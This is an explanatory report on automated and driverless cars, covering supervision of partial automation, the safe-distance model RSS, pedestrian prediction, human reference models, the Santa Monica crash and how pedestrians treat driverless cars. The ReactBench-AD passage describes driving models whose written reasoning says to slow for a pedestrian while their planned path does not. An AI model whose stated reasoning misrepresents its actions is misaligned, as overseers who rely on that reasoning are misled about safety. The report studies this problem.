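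| Share of the car's errors that the driver catches | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5 |
| 90% | 1 |
| 80% | 2, the same as driving by hand |
| 70% | 3 |

A driver who misses one error in ten still halves the number of crashes, so evidence that drivers get distracted does not by itself show that a system is dangerous. The danger depends on whether drivers catch enough of the car's errors, and whether the car improves faster than their attention declines.

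Tesla's data partly support the claim that these systems improve with use. Between 2024 and 2025, the rate of major collisions with Full Self-Driving fell by 43% on busier town streets but rose by 17% on motorways, although the rise was not statistically significant. Tesla also recorded 0.44 signs of driver fatigue per 1,000 motorway miles with the system on, compared with 1.34 in manual driving. Tesla interprets this as evidence that the system makes driving less tiring, but drivers may also use it on easier trips or when they are less tired.

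Supporters also argue that monitoring can keep drivers attentive enough. The evidence for this is weaker, since drivers in the month-long studies learned to satisfy the reminders without paying more attention overall. Homendy uses adaptive cruise control in her own car but avoids lane centring because, she said, "I will get distracted."

Many of the people at risk never chose to use the system. All three people who died in the two BlueCruise crashes were outside the Fords. An owner can reasonably accept some risk for comfort, but that doesn't justify imposing it on someone whose car has broken down. Convenience alone therefore justifies selling partial automation only if the system doesn't make driving more dangerous for others. Good monitoring, automatic braking that works at motorway speed and restrictions on where drivers can use the system would all make it more likely to meet that condition.

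Carmakers could produce much better evidence by choosing at random which interested customers get a new system first, since they can switch features on remotely. They could then count every serious crash in both groups, whether or not the automation was on. Random assignment would keep differences between owners from biasing the comparison, and a crash would still count if the driver took over just before impact. No carmaker appears to have published such a trial.

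### Is it safe to look away with enough warning?

Makers of Level 3 cars agree that people are bad at watching a car that rarely needs their help, so they don't require drivers to do it. Their best argument is that drivers respond reasonably well to a clear signal to take over. In experiments, drivers on average took over well within the ten seconds or more that UN rules normally give them. If the driver doesn't respond, the car stops.

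The strongest reply is that the warning helps only if the car detects the problem. A driver watching a film has almost no chance of catching a failure that the car misses, whereas a Level 2 driver has at least some. In cars that also offer Level 2, drivers can mistake one mode for the other, which adds to the risk.

A Level 3 car can depend less on its driver if it detects problems earlier and stops more safely. But a car that does both very well is expensive to build and hardly needs a human backup. Carmakers have mostly limited the cost and the danger by restricting Level 3 to slow motorway traffic, which makes it less useful to the buyer.

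### Which Level 3 cars can people buy?

Very few people have bought a Level 3 car. Honda was first, offering 100 Legend saloons for lease in Japan in 2021 that could drive themselves in traffic jams. Mercedes-Benz followed in Germany in 2022 with Drive Pilot, which eventually worked at up to 95 km/h there and up to 40 mph in parts of the United States. BMW launched a system for German motorways in 2024 that worked at up to 60 km/h.

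These systems have struggled commercially. The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported in January 2026 that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class because of weak demand and high costs. BMW reportedly made a similar decision about the updated 7 Series. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, had shelved its Level 3 system before launch, partly because of cost and doubts about demand. None of these reports cited crashes as a reason.

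Mercedes is now promoting MB.Drive Assist Pro instead, a supervised system that can handle a whole journey, including city streets. It has more uses than Drive Pilot had, but the driver must once again watch the road constantly. An early-access programme begins in some Californian cities in December 2026, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. King (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, notes that drivers can nudge the car through awkward situations while the system stays on.

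In December 2025, Chinese regulators approved the country's first two Level 3 models, a Changan and an Arcfox, but only for trials by company-run fleets, not for private owners. Launch announcements can be misleading because a carmaker may show a car with Level 3 equipment long before anyone can legally use it. Carscoops published *Volkswagen's Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See* (2026) in July, but *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Volkswagen was only starting tests under a permit in the city of Hefei in October, with deliveries planned for 2027.

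Ford has announced a 2028 launch for its first system that lets drivers look away from the road. General Motors plans to start with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ and then add large petrol SUVs and pickups, but it has given no date for the wider launch (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). The best-known Level 3 options in Europe and the United States are disappearing from new cars, and their replacements are more than a year away.

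### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame when an automated system fails. This protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator", even if that person had little control over what happened.

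Her examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off and the pilots made serious errors in handling the aircraft. They had to take over in a confusing emergency, and they had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude because the autopilot normally did it.

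The aftermath of the Uber crash in Tempe partly fits this pattern. Uber had disabled the car's emergency braking and removed the second operator, but Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable. The remaining operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Blaming the operator can be fair, since she could have put her phone away, but that doesn't excuse Uber, because both can be responsible for the same death. Courts can divide the blame, as the jury did when it found Tesla partly responsible for the Key Largo crash.

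Elish's argument is more persuasive when drivers do what the manufacturer asks and still crash, as did the drivers in the Volvo experiments who hit an obstacle they were looking at. After a similar crash on a public road, the police would probably record that the driver had a clear view and failed to brake. They might not record how well the car had driven until then, which gave the driver good reason to expect it to brake.

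## What do automated cars assume about the people around them?

Software that drives a car without a human backup has to predict what everyone else on the road will do. Most designs assume that people will keep moving roughly as they are now, follow the rules of the road and react to the car in ordinary ways. No car could get through traffic without these assumptions, and they are usually right, but they fail when somebody does something rare. In tests published in November 2026, several of the newest research models barely reacted even to a pedestrian directly in their path.

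### From a detected person to a planned path

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) divides an automated car's work into sensing, planning and acting. Prediction links sensing to planning. When the sensors detect a pedestrian near the kerb, the software classifies her, estimates her position and speed, and tracks her over time. Uber's test car in Tempe failed at the tracking stage.

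The software then forecasts where she will go. According to *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018), the simplest method is to assume that a person will keep their current velocity, while more complex ones learn from examples how people drive. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, describes how a standard tool called a Kalman filter adds probabilities to the simple method. It projects the person's position forward with a margin of error that grows until a new measurement corrects it. If the estimate of a pedestrian's speed is wrong by 0.5 metres per second, the forecast of her position will be wrong by two metres after four seconds, which is more than half the width of a typical lane.

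A pedestrian at a corner could wait, cross in front of the car or turn down the side street. A single forecast describes these options poorly, even with a wide margin of error, so more advanced methods predict several paths and give each a probability. Trautman's method uses recordings of people walking to learn how they tend to move, and it allows for several destinations.

The planner compares the car's possible paths with these forecasts, gives each outcome a penalty, and chooses the path with the lowest average penalty, weighted by probability. In this invented example, keeping the same speed has a penalty of 0 if the pedestrian waits and 1,000 if she steps out. Slowing down has a penalty of 5 for the delay, plus 100 if she steps out, because the car might still hit her at low speed. Stopping has a penalty of 30 either way.

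| Predicted chance that she steps out | Keep speed | Slow down | Stop | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 5.1 | 30 | Keep speed |
| 5% | 50 | 10 | 30 | Slow down |
| 50% | 500 | 55 | 30 | Stop |

If the car forecasts a 0.1% chance that a person will step out when the true chance is 5%, it will pass in front of them at full speed. The car carries out only the first part of its plan before measuring and planning again, so it can correct a bad forecast if there is still time to brake.

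### Why prediction is circular

A car that forecasts a pedestrian's path and then plans around it treats that path as something it can observe but not change. Yet the pedestrian may step out because the car is slowing down. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of a car that starts nudging into another lane, causing the cars there to slow down. The car needs a forecast to choose its plan, but the right forecast depends on that plan.

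This also makes the software hard to test. People in a recording can't react when the car behaves differently from the one recorded. Simulated people can, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator can match reality for one version of the driving software and not for the next. If the new version very occasionally makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers, the simulator may not reproduce their confusion, because the old version never caused it. They conclude that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving software itself. That seems too pessimistic for everyday situations, where companies have plenty of recordings to check against, but validating a simulator for rare situations is a serious problem.

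### The freezing robot

In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) named the freezing robot problem, which arises when a planner treats people as moving obstacles. As a crowd gets denser, the forecasts of where everyone might be cover more of the space ahead. Eventually the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes a needless detour.

Trautman showed that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where each person intends to walk, so more precise forecasts can't always prevent freezing, though they leave larger gaps between people. If two people approach shoulder to shoulder, their intended paths leave no room between them, so the robot goes around them, although they would have moved apart to let it through. In one test, a robot trying to make way for people ran into a wall.

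People get through crowds by making room for each other. Trautman's planner for a mobile robot therefore forecast everyone's path together, including the robot's, so that the predicted paths bent around one another. The robot then followed the path forecast for it. In 488 runs in a busy university dining hall, this planner did about as well as a person steering the robot remotely, even with nearly one person per square metre. A planner without this model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

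The robot had help from cameras mounted above the hall, and a mistake about who will make room is much less dangerous at a lunch counter than on a motorway. But cars face the same basic problem, because a car trying to join dense traffic may never find a gap if it assumes that nobody will let it in.

### Planning that counts on a reaction

In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) built people's reactions into the car's plan. They modelled a human driver as choosing the action that scores best on a reward function, which might favour making progress and penalise getting too close to other cars. They estimated this function with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people seem to want from what they do.

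For each manoeuvre *m* that the car could make, the planner works out the driver's best reply, *h*. It then chooses the manoeuvre that gives the car the best result once the driver has replied:

h\*(m) = the h that maximises H(m, h)

m\* = the m that maximises C(m, h\*(m))

Here H is the driver's reward, C is the car's reward, and the asterisk marks the best choice. In a poster on *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, a car that treats the driver as a moving obstacle merges behind them, while one that anticipates the driver's braking merges in front. In other situations, the planner blocked two lanes to get a driver to use a third, or backed up slightly at a junction so that the other driver would go first. Nobody had programmed these behaviours, and a user study suggested that real people responded as intended.

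The danger is that the person may not respond. Suppose an automated car merges 20 metres ahead of a driver who is travelling 5 metres per second faster, and its planning is based on that driver braking at 3 metres per second squared. The gap shrinks by about 4 metres while the driver brakes to match speeds, so the driver has to start braking within about 3.2 seconds. Some people supervising an automated car in the Volvo track tests looked away from the road for much longer than that, and the driver behind may also be supervising one.

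A planner can allow for this by treating people as only roughly rational. In the poster's version, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. If the reward for yielding is two points higher than for not yielding, the driver yields with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. A planner that models only the driver's best response leaves out the 12% chance that the driver doesn't yield.

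The car can also test the driver's response before committing to a move. In Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues' *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), the car inches forward at a junction to find out whether it can go. This is safer than assuming how the driver will respond, as long as the car can still stop. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* warns that planners that treat traffic as a game are making cars more aggressive, and proposes that planners also take courtesy into account.

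The driver models can also be poor. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) tested one from the research literature on 3,279 real motorway lane changes. The researchers fitted the model to each lane change and then put it in the same situation. It crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases and kept unrealistic safety margins in the rest. A planner that relied on this model would often have planned around behaviour that no human driver was going to show, although the 41.7% is not a crash rate for cars that use such a model.

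### How much distance is safe?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that sets limits a car must respect however it makes its predictions. It turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematics, starting from five rules: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take the right of way when others haven't given it, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

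For the first rule, they calculated the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction. They assumed that the front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car keeps accelerating until it responds, then brakes less hard, and both cars continue braking until they stop. The minimum gap is:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
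| d | Smallest safe gap, from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car | To be calculated |
| v | Speed of the rear car | 30 m/s |
| u | Speed of the front car | 30 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | Most the rear car accelerates before it responds | 3 m/s² |
| b | Least the rear car then brakes | 4 m/s² |
| B | Most the front car brakes | 8 m/s² |

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, which is 15 + 0.375 metres. By then it is travelling at 31.5 metres per second and needs another 124.03 metres to stop. The front car travels 56.25 metres while stopping, which the formula subtracts. The result is about 83 metres, or 2.8 seconds at that speed. (If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum gap is zero.)

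The proof that this works is fairly simple. The cars can't collide while the gap is safe. Once it becomes unsafe, the rear car starts braking within ρ seconds, and the formula has left just enough room for that delay and the braking. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for cars in a single line, using software that checks mathematical proofs.

On a busy motorway, though, other drivers will move into an 83-metre gap. The automated car must then drop back to restore its distance, which opens another gap, so a rule that is safe in theory can be very hard to follow in traffic.

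### Who decides what is reasonable?

The safe gap depends heavily on the assumptions about braking and response time. In this table, each row changes one value from the example.

| Assumption | Safe gap | Time at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 83 m | 2.8 s |
| Rear car also brakes at 8 m/s² | 21 m | 0.7 s |
| Front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 64 m | 2.1 s |
| Rear car takes 1 s to respond | 111 m | 3.7 s |
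| Front car could stop instantly | 139 m | 4.6 s |

The proof holds only if the front car never brakes harder than the rear car assumes. A car that runs into a stationary lorry can stop in far less than 56 metres, and the car behind may then hit it despite following the rule. Assuming that every car could stop instantly would cover this case, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that assumption because traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set the rule's values, since these determine what each driver may expect of everyone else.

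*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends partly on what a society accepts. A society could require cars to change lanes only when nobody else would have to slow down, but in most places such cars would block traffic.

An automated car passing a row of parked vehicles can't fully see between them, so it has to assume how fast a person might come out. It will drive very slowly down every residential street if it allows for a running child at every gap, but if it assumes that nobody will run out, it may be going too fast to stop when somebody does.

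RSS is meant to ensure that an automated car never causes a crash and can make up for other people's reasonable mistakes. It isn't meant to prevent every crash, because a car in the middle lane of a crowded motorway can't stop the vehicles around it from hitting it. Passengers and pedestrians may care more about whether a crash happens than about who caused it.

### Comparing the car with an attentive human

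Another way to define reasonable behaviour is by what a good human driver would have done. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains that UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 cars, uses the simulated performance of "a skilled and attentive human driver" to separate preventable collisions from unpreventable ones. UN News (2026) reports that newer UN rules require automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver.

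A simulated human needs a response time that varies with the situation. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that it is hard to decide when to start measuring that time. When a car creeps out of a side road, for example, there may be no single moment when the danger begins. Waymo's researchers start measuring when the other road user's behaviour first becomes surprising. The more slowly the evidence builds up, the longer the modelled driver takes to respond.

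NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", is a driver model fitted to real crashes and near-crashes in which drivers had their eyes on the road. Waymo uses it to set its own pass mark for its cars. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that the company can make the test stricter or easier by changing the modelled response time.

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) ran simulations based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. They replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's unexpected action, first with Waymo's software and then with the NIEON model. In the 16 cases that required urgent action, Waymo's software prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON.

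A difference of two collisions in 16 is small, and all four researchers worked for Waymo. But the model is a demanding standard, since it is always attentive and no real driver is. The result is good evidence that the software responds well to sudden danger, but much weaker evidence of how well it avoids danger, because the modelled human starts each simulation at whatever speed Waymo's software had chosen.

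### The child in Santa Monica

This limitation is highly relevant to a crash on 23 January 2026. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), an empty Waymo was passing a queue of cars near a school in Santa Monica, California, at about 8.30 am. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last car in the queue and moved quickly between it and the large SUV in front, into the Waymo's path. The collision left her with minor injuries.

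Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the car's quick reaction made the energy of the impact more than 80% lower than it would have been with that driver.

The comparison assumes that the human would also have been driving at 17 mph. That was below the 25 mph limit, but the car had left a 15 mph school zone only about 40 feet earlier. McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026) reports that a crossing guard and several double-parked cars were nearby. A careful driver might have slowed down because of them.

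The car could have stopped in time if it had been going slightly slower. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so the braking that slowed the car from 17 mph to 6 mph could have stopped it completely from √(17² − 6²), or about 16 mph. This is a rough calculation, because the reported speeds are approximate and the girl was also moving. A human who reacted more slowly would have needed an even lower speed to stop in time.

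Waymo's model therefore supports the claim that its car braked better than an attentive human would have from the same speed, but it can't show that a careful human would have hit the child. The US road-safety regulator is examining whether the car was cautious enough, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

### A model that can anticipate danger

In June 2026, Waymo introduced a newer model, ReD (Reference Driver), which it developed with Delft University of Technology. Waymo (2026) says ReD can represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether, so it could address NIEON's main weakness.

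In the underlying model, described in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025), the driver simulates several possible futures for another car and assumes that it will follow the rules until there is evidence that it won't. Surprise accumulates as events depart from these expectations, and once it reaches a threshold, the modelled driver looks for a new plan. In one simulation, the car ahead braked suddenly, and the modelled driver took 1.4 seconds to respond: 0.6 to notice, 0.6 to decide and 0.2 to move a foot to the brake.

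The model also reproduces a human failure. In a British simulator study, an oncoming car suddenly steered towards the participant's lane at a steep, medium or shallow angle. Most people avoided it at the steep and shallow angles, but most hit it at the medium angle, which sent it straight at them. In that version the model crashed in 82.3% of its runs, partly because it predicted that the other car would return to its lane. Letting the model consider ten times as many plans reduced the figure to 51.6%. The similarity to people makes the model realistic, but an automated car could match human drivers and still crash most of the time in that situation.

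Schumann and colleagues tested the model on three kinds of conflict, all between cars already on a collision course or about to be on one. They set the model's parameters by hand to fit the first two, then used the same settings for the third. Those tests don't show how much a careful driver would slow down beside a line of cars outside a school, so anyone using the model to judge the Santa Monica crash would need different evidence.

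### Learned planners and rare hazards

Many newer systems learn to plan from recordings of human driving. Dangerous moments are rare in these recordings, and Schumann and colleagues note that this makes it hard to learn human-like collision avoidance from data alone. Some developers hope that large pretrained models will help, because these models have learned about many unusual situations from text, images or video.

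In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested this with six research models. Four build on models that interpret images and language, and two (DriveWAM and SimWAM) build on models that generate video. The researchers took real driving scenes and inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car where the recorded car was about to go. They compared each model's plans for the original and edited scenes. Only the inserted object and its shadow had changed, so any difference between the plans was a reaction to the object.

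The table shows by how many percentage points the share of safe plans rose when the object was visible to the model. In each case, the car would have reached the object's position in two seconds.

| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | +35.1 | +35.7 | +25.7 |
| Alpamayo 2 | +34.1 | +15.9 | +25.2 |
| AutoVLA | +0.9 | +1.0 | +3.3 |
| DriveWAM | +0.1 | +2.1 | +5.6 |
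| ReCogDrive | +0.4 | +0.4 | +1.9 |
| SimWAM | +0.2 | +0.7 | +2.3 |

The Alpamayo models were tested on a different set of scenes, closer to those they had trained on, so their figures are not directly comparable with the rest. Even in Alpamayo 1.5's best result, 62% of its plans were unsafe. An ordinary object detector found the objects in 99.3% of the front-camera images, so they were not too hard to see. Leaving out the cases where even hard braking could not have prevented a collision barely changed the results.

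The Alpamayo models write out their reasoning before they plan a path. When the researchers inserted a pedestrian, the reasoning usually included the pedestrian and the need to slow down or stop, but in most cases the planned path did not slow the car enough. A company that checked only the written reasoning would think the car was much safer than it was.

Ordinary test scores can also be misleading. Over three stages of training, ReCogDrive's score on a standard driving benchmark rose from 84.1 to 90.8, but at speeds below 20 km/h, the improvement it gained from seeing a stationary car fell from 10.4 percentage points to 3.3. Theodoridis and colleagues cite two similar studies by other teams. One removed pedestrians from real scenes and found that planners had rarely been avoiding them. The other inserted hazards and found that planners often drove into them.

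These results are not crash rates for cars on the road. The test used research models, and a commercial car may have separate emergency braking. It also scored only one plan from each model, so it didn't count reactions that would have come a moment later.

The researchers reduced this weakness by briefly training ReCogDrive on edited scenes, some with an object in the car's path and others with the same object safely to one side. Its average improvement rose from 0.5 to 41.4 percentage points, while its ordinary driving score fell only from 86.2 to 86.0. It also braked for animals, which it had not seen in this training, and its share of safe plans in real scenes with a nearly stationary vehicle ahead rose from 6.8% to 54.2%. But these hazards were already visible and usually called for braking, so the results don't show whether the model could slow down for a child still hidden behind a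 parked car.

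## How do pedestrians and cyclists behave around cars with no driver?

Most people cross in front of a driverless car much as they would in front of any other. They judge by its distance, its speed and whether it is slowing down, and they seldom need to see a driver to do so. This could change once people learn that driverless cars always stop for them, because stepping out would then carry almost no risk. Some people already stop these cars on purpose, but nobody has shown that pedestrians in general are getting bolder.

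### How people decide to cross

A pedestrian at the kerb has to judge whether the next car will arrive before they reach the other side. At a typical adult walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, crossing two lanes (about 7 metres) takes five seconds. A car at 30 mph covers 67 metres in that time, while one at 20 mph covers 45. Someone who walks at 0.9 metres per second needs almost eight seconds to cross, so they need a gap of about 104 metres if the car is going 30 mph.

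When the gap is too short, a pedestrian can still cross if the car slows down, so people also watch for braking. Drivers know this and use their speed as a signal. *Ghost Driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes research in which drivers kept their speed up as they approached a crossing to show that they did not intend to give way.

The US Department of Transportation advises pedestrians to make eye contact with drivers to be sure the drivers have seen them. This is hard at the distances above, because a person 67 metres away can barely make out a face behind a windscreen, let alone where the driver is looking. People must therefore often decide whether to cross before eye contact is possible. *On face value* (Large, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers who have observed ordinary traffic disagree about how important eye contact is, and that some found very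 little of it.

Eye contact probably matters most when a car is close and slow and it isn't clear who should go first, such as at the exit of a car park. Rothenbücher and colleagues cite a field experiment in which drivers stopped more often for pedestrians who stared at them. Staring has no such effect on a driverless car.

### Hiding the driver

To see how people react to a car with no visible driver, the same researchers hid a driver inside a costume shaped like a car seat. He could see out through thin black fabric and steered with the bottom of the wheel. The car was a Volkswagen e-Golf with sensors on the roof and stickers that read "Stanford Autonomous Car". Over three days in early 2015, the team filmed 67 people on the Stanford campus, 49 where a car park exit crossed a pavement and 18 at a traffic circle popular with cyclists.

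Of the 30 people the researchers interviewed afterwards, 24 had noticed that there was no visible driver and 26 thought the car was driving itself. Most people still took a normal path in front of it. Only two of the 67 clearly avoided the car by walking around it, both on the second day, when the hidden driver was deliberately less predictable. He approached faster, braked later and, after stopping, briefly moved off again just as the pedestrian was about to cross. Others hesitated or stopped when this happened, and looked repeatedly for a driver.

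Two people out of 67 is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 10%. The experiment didn't include a car with a visible driver for comparison, so it can show that few people did anything unusual, but not that they behaved exactly as they would around an ordinary car. Students in Silicon Valley may also be unusually relaxed about new technology. One pedestrian, annoyed when the car crept forward, said they would have reacted much more negatively to a human driver.

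The results of later experiments mostly agree on what people do but differ on how they feel. *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports a test in everyday traffic of a car whose driver was hidden. Some pedestrians were surprised and others noticed nothing odd, but all crossed in front of the car. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) compares three earlier experiments. In two of them, people crossed similarly whether or not the car seemed to have a driver, while in the third they were less comfortable when the car seemed to have no driver.

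*Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (2019) summarises the most negative result, which comes from an experiment with a dummy steering wheel. Many participants said they would not cross in front of a driverless car, because nothing would confirm that it had detected them. Most were willing to cross if a driver made eye contact. Where such answers conflict with what people did on real streets, the street behaviour is better evidence, because it is easy to say in an experiment that you wouldn't cross, while a real pedestrian may be in a hurry, such as a student late for a lecture.

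In all these tests, a hidden person was still driving and may have braked and pulled away much as people normally do. The tests therefore show how pedestrians respond to a driver's seat that looks empty, but provide little evidence of how they respond to the way software drives.

### Why it could pay to step out

The urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball used game theory to work out what might happen once pedestrians understand how driverless cars behave. His *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) treats crossing the street as a version of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A pedestrian and a driver each want the other to give way, but a collision is far worse for both than a short wait.

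The losses in this table are invented and measured in seconds. In a collision, each side loses a million seconds, or about 12 days, to represent a serious injury and its consequences.

| | Car gives way | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | Pedestrian loses 0, car loses 8 | Each loses 1,000,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian loses 5, car loses 8 | Pedestrian loses 5, car loses 0 |

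With a human driver, two outcomes are stable. Either the pedestrian waits and the driver keeps going, or the pedestrian steps out and the driver stops. In both cases, neither would gain by acting differently unless the other did too. Law and custom help to settle which outcome happens at a particular crossing.

If a car always gives way, a pedestrian loses nothing by stepping out and five seconds by waiting, so stepping out is always better. Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians would be able to cross with impunity. He thought this could help make neighbourhoods more pleasant to walk in, but that it would slow driverless cars down and could put people off using them.

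The delay could be considerable. A car takes 144 seconds to drive a mile at 25 mph. If ten people step out in front of it during that mile and each delays it by eight seconds, the trip takes 224 seconds, at an average of 16 mph. Any human drivers stuck behind it lose the same time.

But the prediction depends on pedestrians being extremely confident that the car will stop. If there is a chance *q* that it won't, the average loss from stepping out is 1,000,000 × *q* seconds, which is less than the five-second wait only if *q* is below 1 in 200,000. Nobody could learn from personal experience that a car is that reliable. A cautious pedestrian can manage without that confidence by putting one foot in the road and checking that the car is slowing before going further.

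### Do people take advantage of cars that stop?

Soni and Fox (2026) tested a step-by-step version of this game in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*. In their model, the car and the pedestrian repeatedly choose to go fast or slow as they approach each other. Each becomes more likely to give way as they get closer, but there is always a small chance that the car won't, so pedestrians can't count on it to do so. This uncertainty is meant to prevent the freezing that Trautman and Krause described, in which a cautious robot never gets through a crowd.

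Twenty-seven volunteers each crossed 20 times in front of a small automated vehicle. For safety, it moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, so the volunteers had to take tiny steps to match its speed, and a passenger held a switch that cut the power when released. When a pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to meet, the pedestrian went first 57% of the time.

The volunteers acted as though a collision would be no worse than losing about three seconds. That is far too low for a real road, but they had little reason to fear such a slow vehicle. Soni and Fox suggest that people may have been avoiding the discomfort of having it come too close, and that a car could use this discomfort, instead of the risk of a collision, to deter people from stepping in front of it. Even so, a company would find it hard to defend deliberately driving close to people to teach them to wait.

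The passenger had to make three emergency stops in the 540 crossings. Each time, the volunteer later said they had been testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without the safety switch. This is a small demonstration of Millard-Ball's point, since a few people took more risks when they knew something would stop the vehicle.

People have also done this on ordinary streets. Large and colleagues cite hidden-driver experiments, mostly in North America, in which some pedestrians played with the car to test its sensors and others were aggressive towards it. The researchers call deliberate harassment "griefing". It happens to real driverless taxis too. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. In September 2024, two men there stood in front of a Waymo to stop it leaving and pestered the woman inside for her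 phone number. A human driver might have edged forward or reversed away, but the men could rely on the car to stay put.

Some attacks on driverless cars have little to do with how the cars drive or with people trying to cross the road. A crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed and burned a Waymo in February 2024, and people set several more on fire during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025. The cars were easy targets because they stopped and had nobody inside to defend them.

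These incidents show that some people will exploit a car that always stops, but not how common this is. Most pedestrians probably hold back because they don't notice that the driver is missing, doubt that the car has detected them, or wait out of habit or to obey the law. In mixed traffic, the car in the next lane usually has a human driver, so a person who relies on the driverless car to stop could still walk in front of a human-driven car that doesn't.

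Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than human drivers over more than 220 million driverless miles, though companies have no common way of reporting such data, according to *Axios' Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). Crash figures can't show whether pedestrians are bolder around driverless cars, because a car that stops in time for someone who steps out is delayed but has no crash to report.

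Most hidden-driver experiments observe people the first time they meet a car that appears driverless, whereas Millard-Ball's prediction is about what people do after hundreds of encounters. The normal behaviour at Stanford in 2015 is therefore weak evidence against the prediction. A better test, which nobody appears to have published, would compare how often people step out in front of driverless taxis and ordinary cars at the same crossings, and repeat the count every year.

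### Lights, faces and messages

Some designers want to replace the missing driver's gestures with lights, text or a face on the outside of the car. Researchers call these external human-machine interfaces. Their value is disputed, and Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou asked in the title of a 2022 paper whether the interfaces are a "gimmick or necessity".

Large and colleagues tested three displays on a car with a hidden driver, filming 520 pedestrians on a British road. The displays showed a human face, a simple picture of a car or an abstract pattern, and were meant to tell people what the car was doing, whether it had detected them and what it would do next. Many of the 64 people who answered a survey said they had still relied on the car's movement. They nevertheless wanted future driverless cars to communicate with them. They found the face and the car picture clearer and more trustworthy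 than the abstract pattern, and liked the face best.

Pedestrians also looked at the face more often and for longer. Large and colleagues consider this an advantage, but on a busy road a friendly face could distract people from traffic in the next lane. A message that is accurate about one car can still lead a person into the path of another. When a Waymo stopped for the school bus in Austin, for example, a human driver went past in the lane beside it.

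The Highway Code tells British drivers not to wave, flash their lights or use the horn to invite people across. Most researchers similarly think that a driverless car should signal what it is about to do, such as stop, and leave pedestrians to decide whether to cross. This is sensible, but people in a hurry may well treat "I am stopping" as "it is safe to cross".

Much of the evidence for displays comes from virtual reality or from very artificial trials. In *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a display and slow driving made people more willing to cross, but nobody actually crossed in front of the car. In *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian-Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021), researchers tested how explaining a display to pedestrians affected their trust and decisions, but for safety the car averaged about 4 km/h, slower than most people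 walk.

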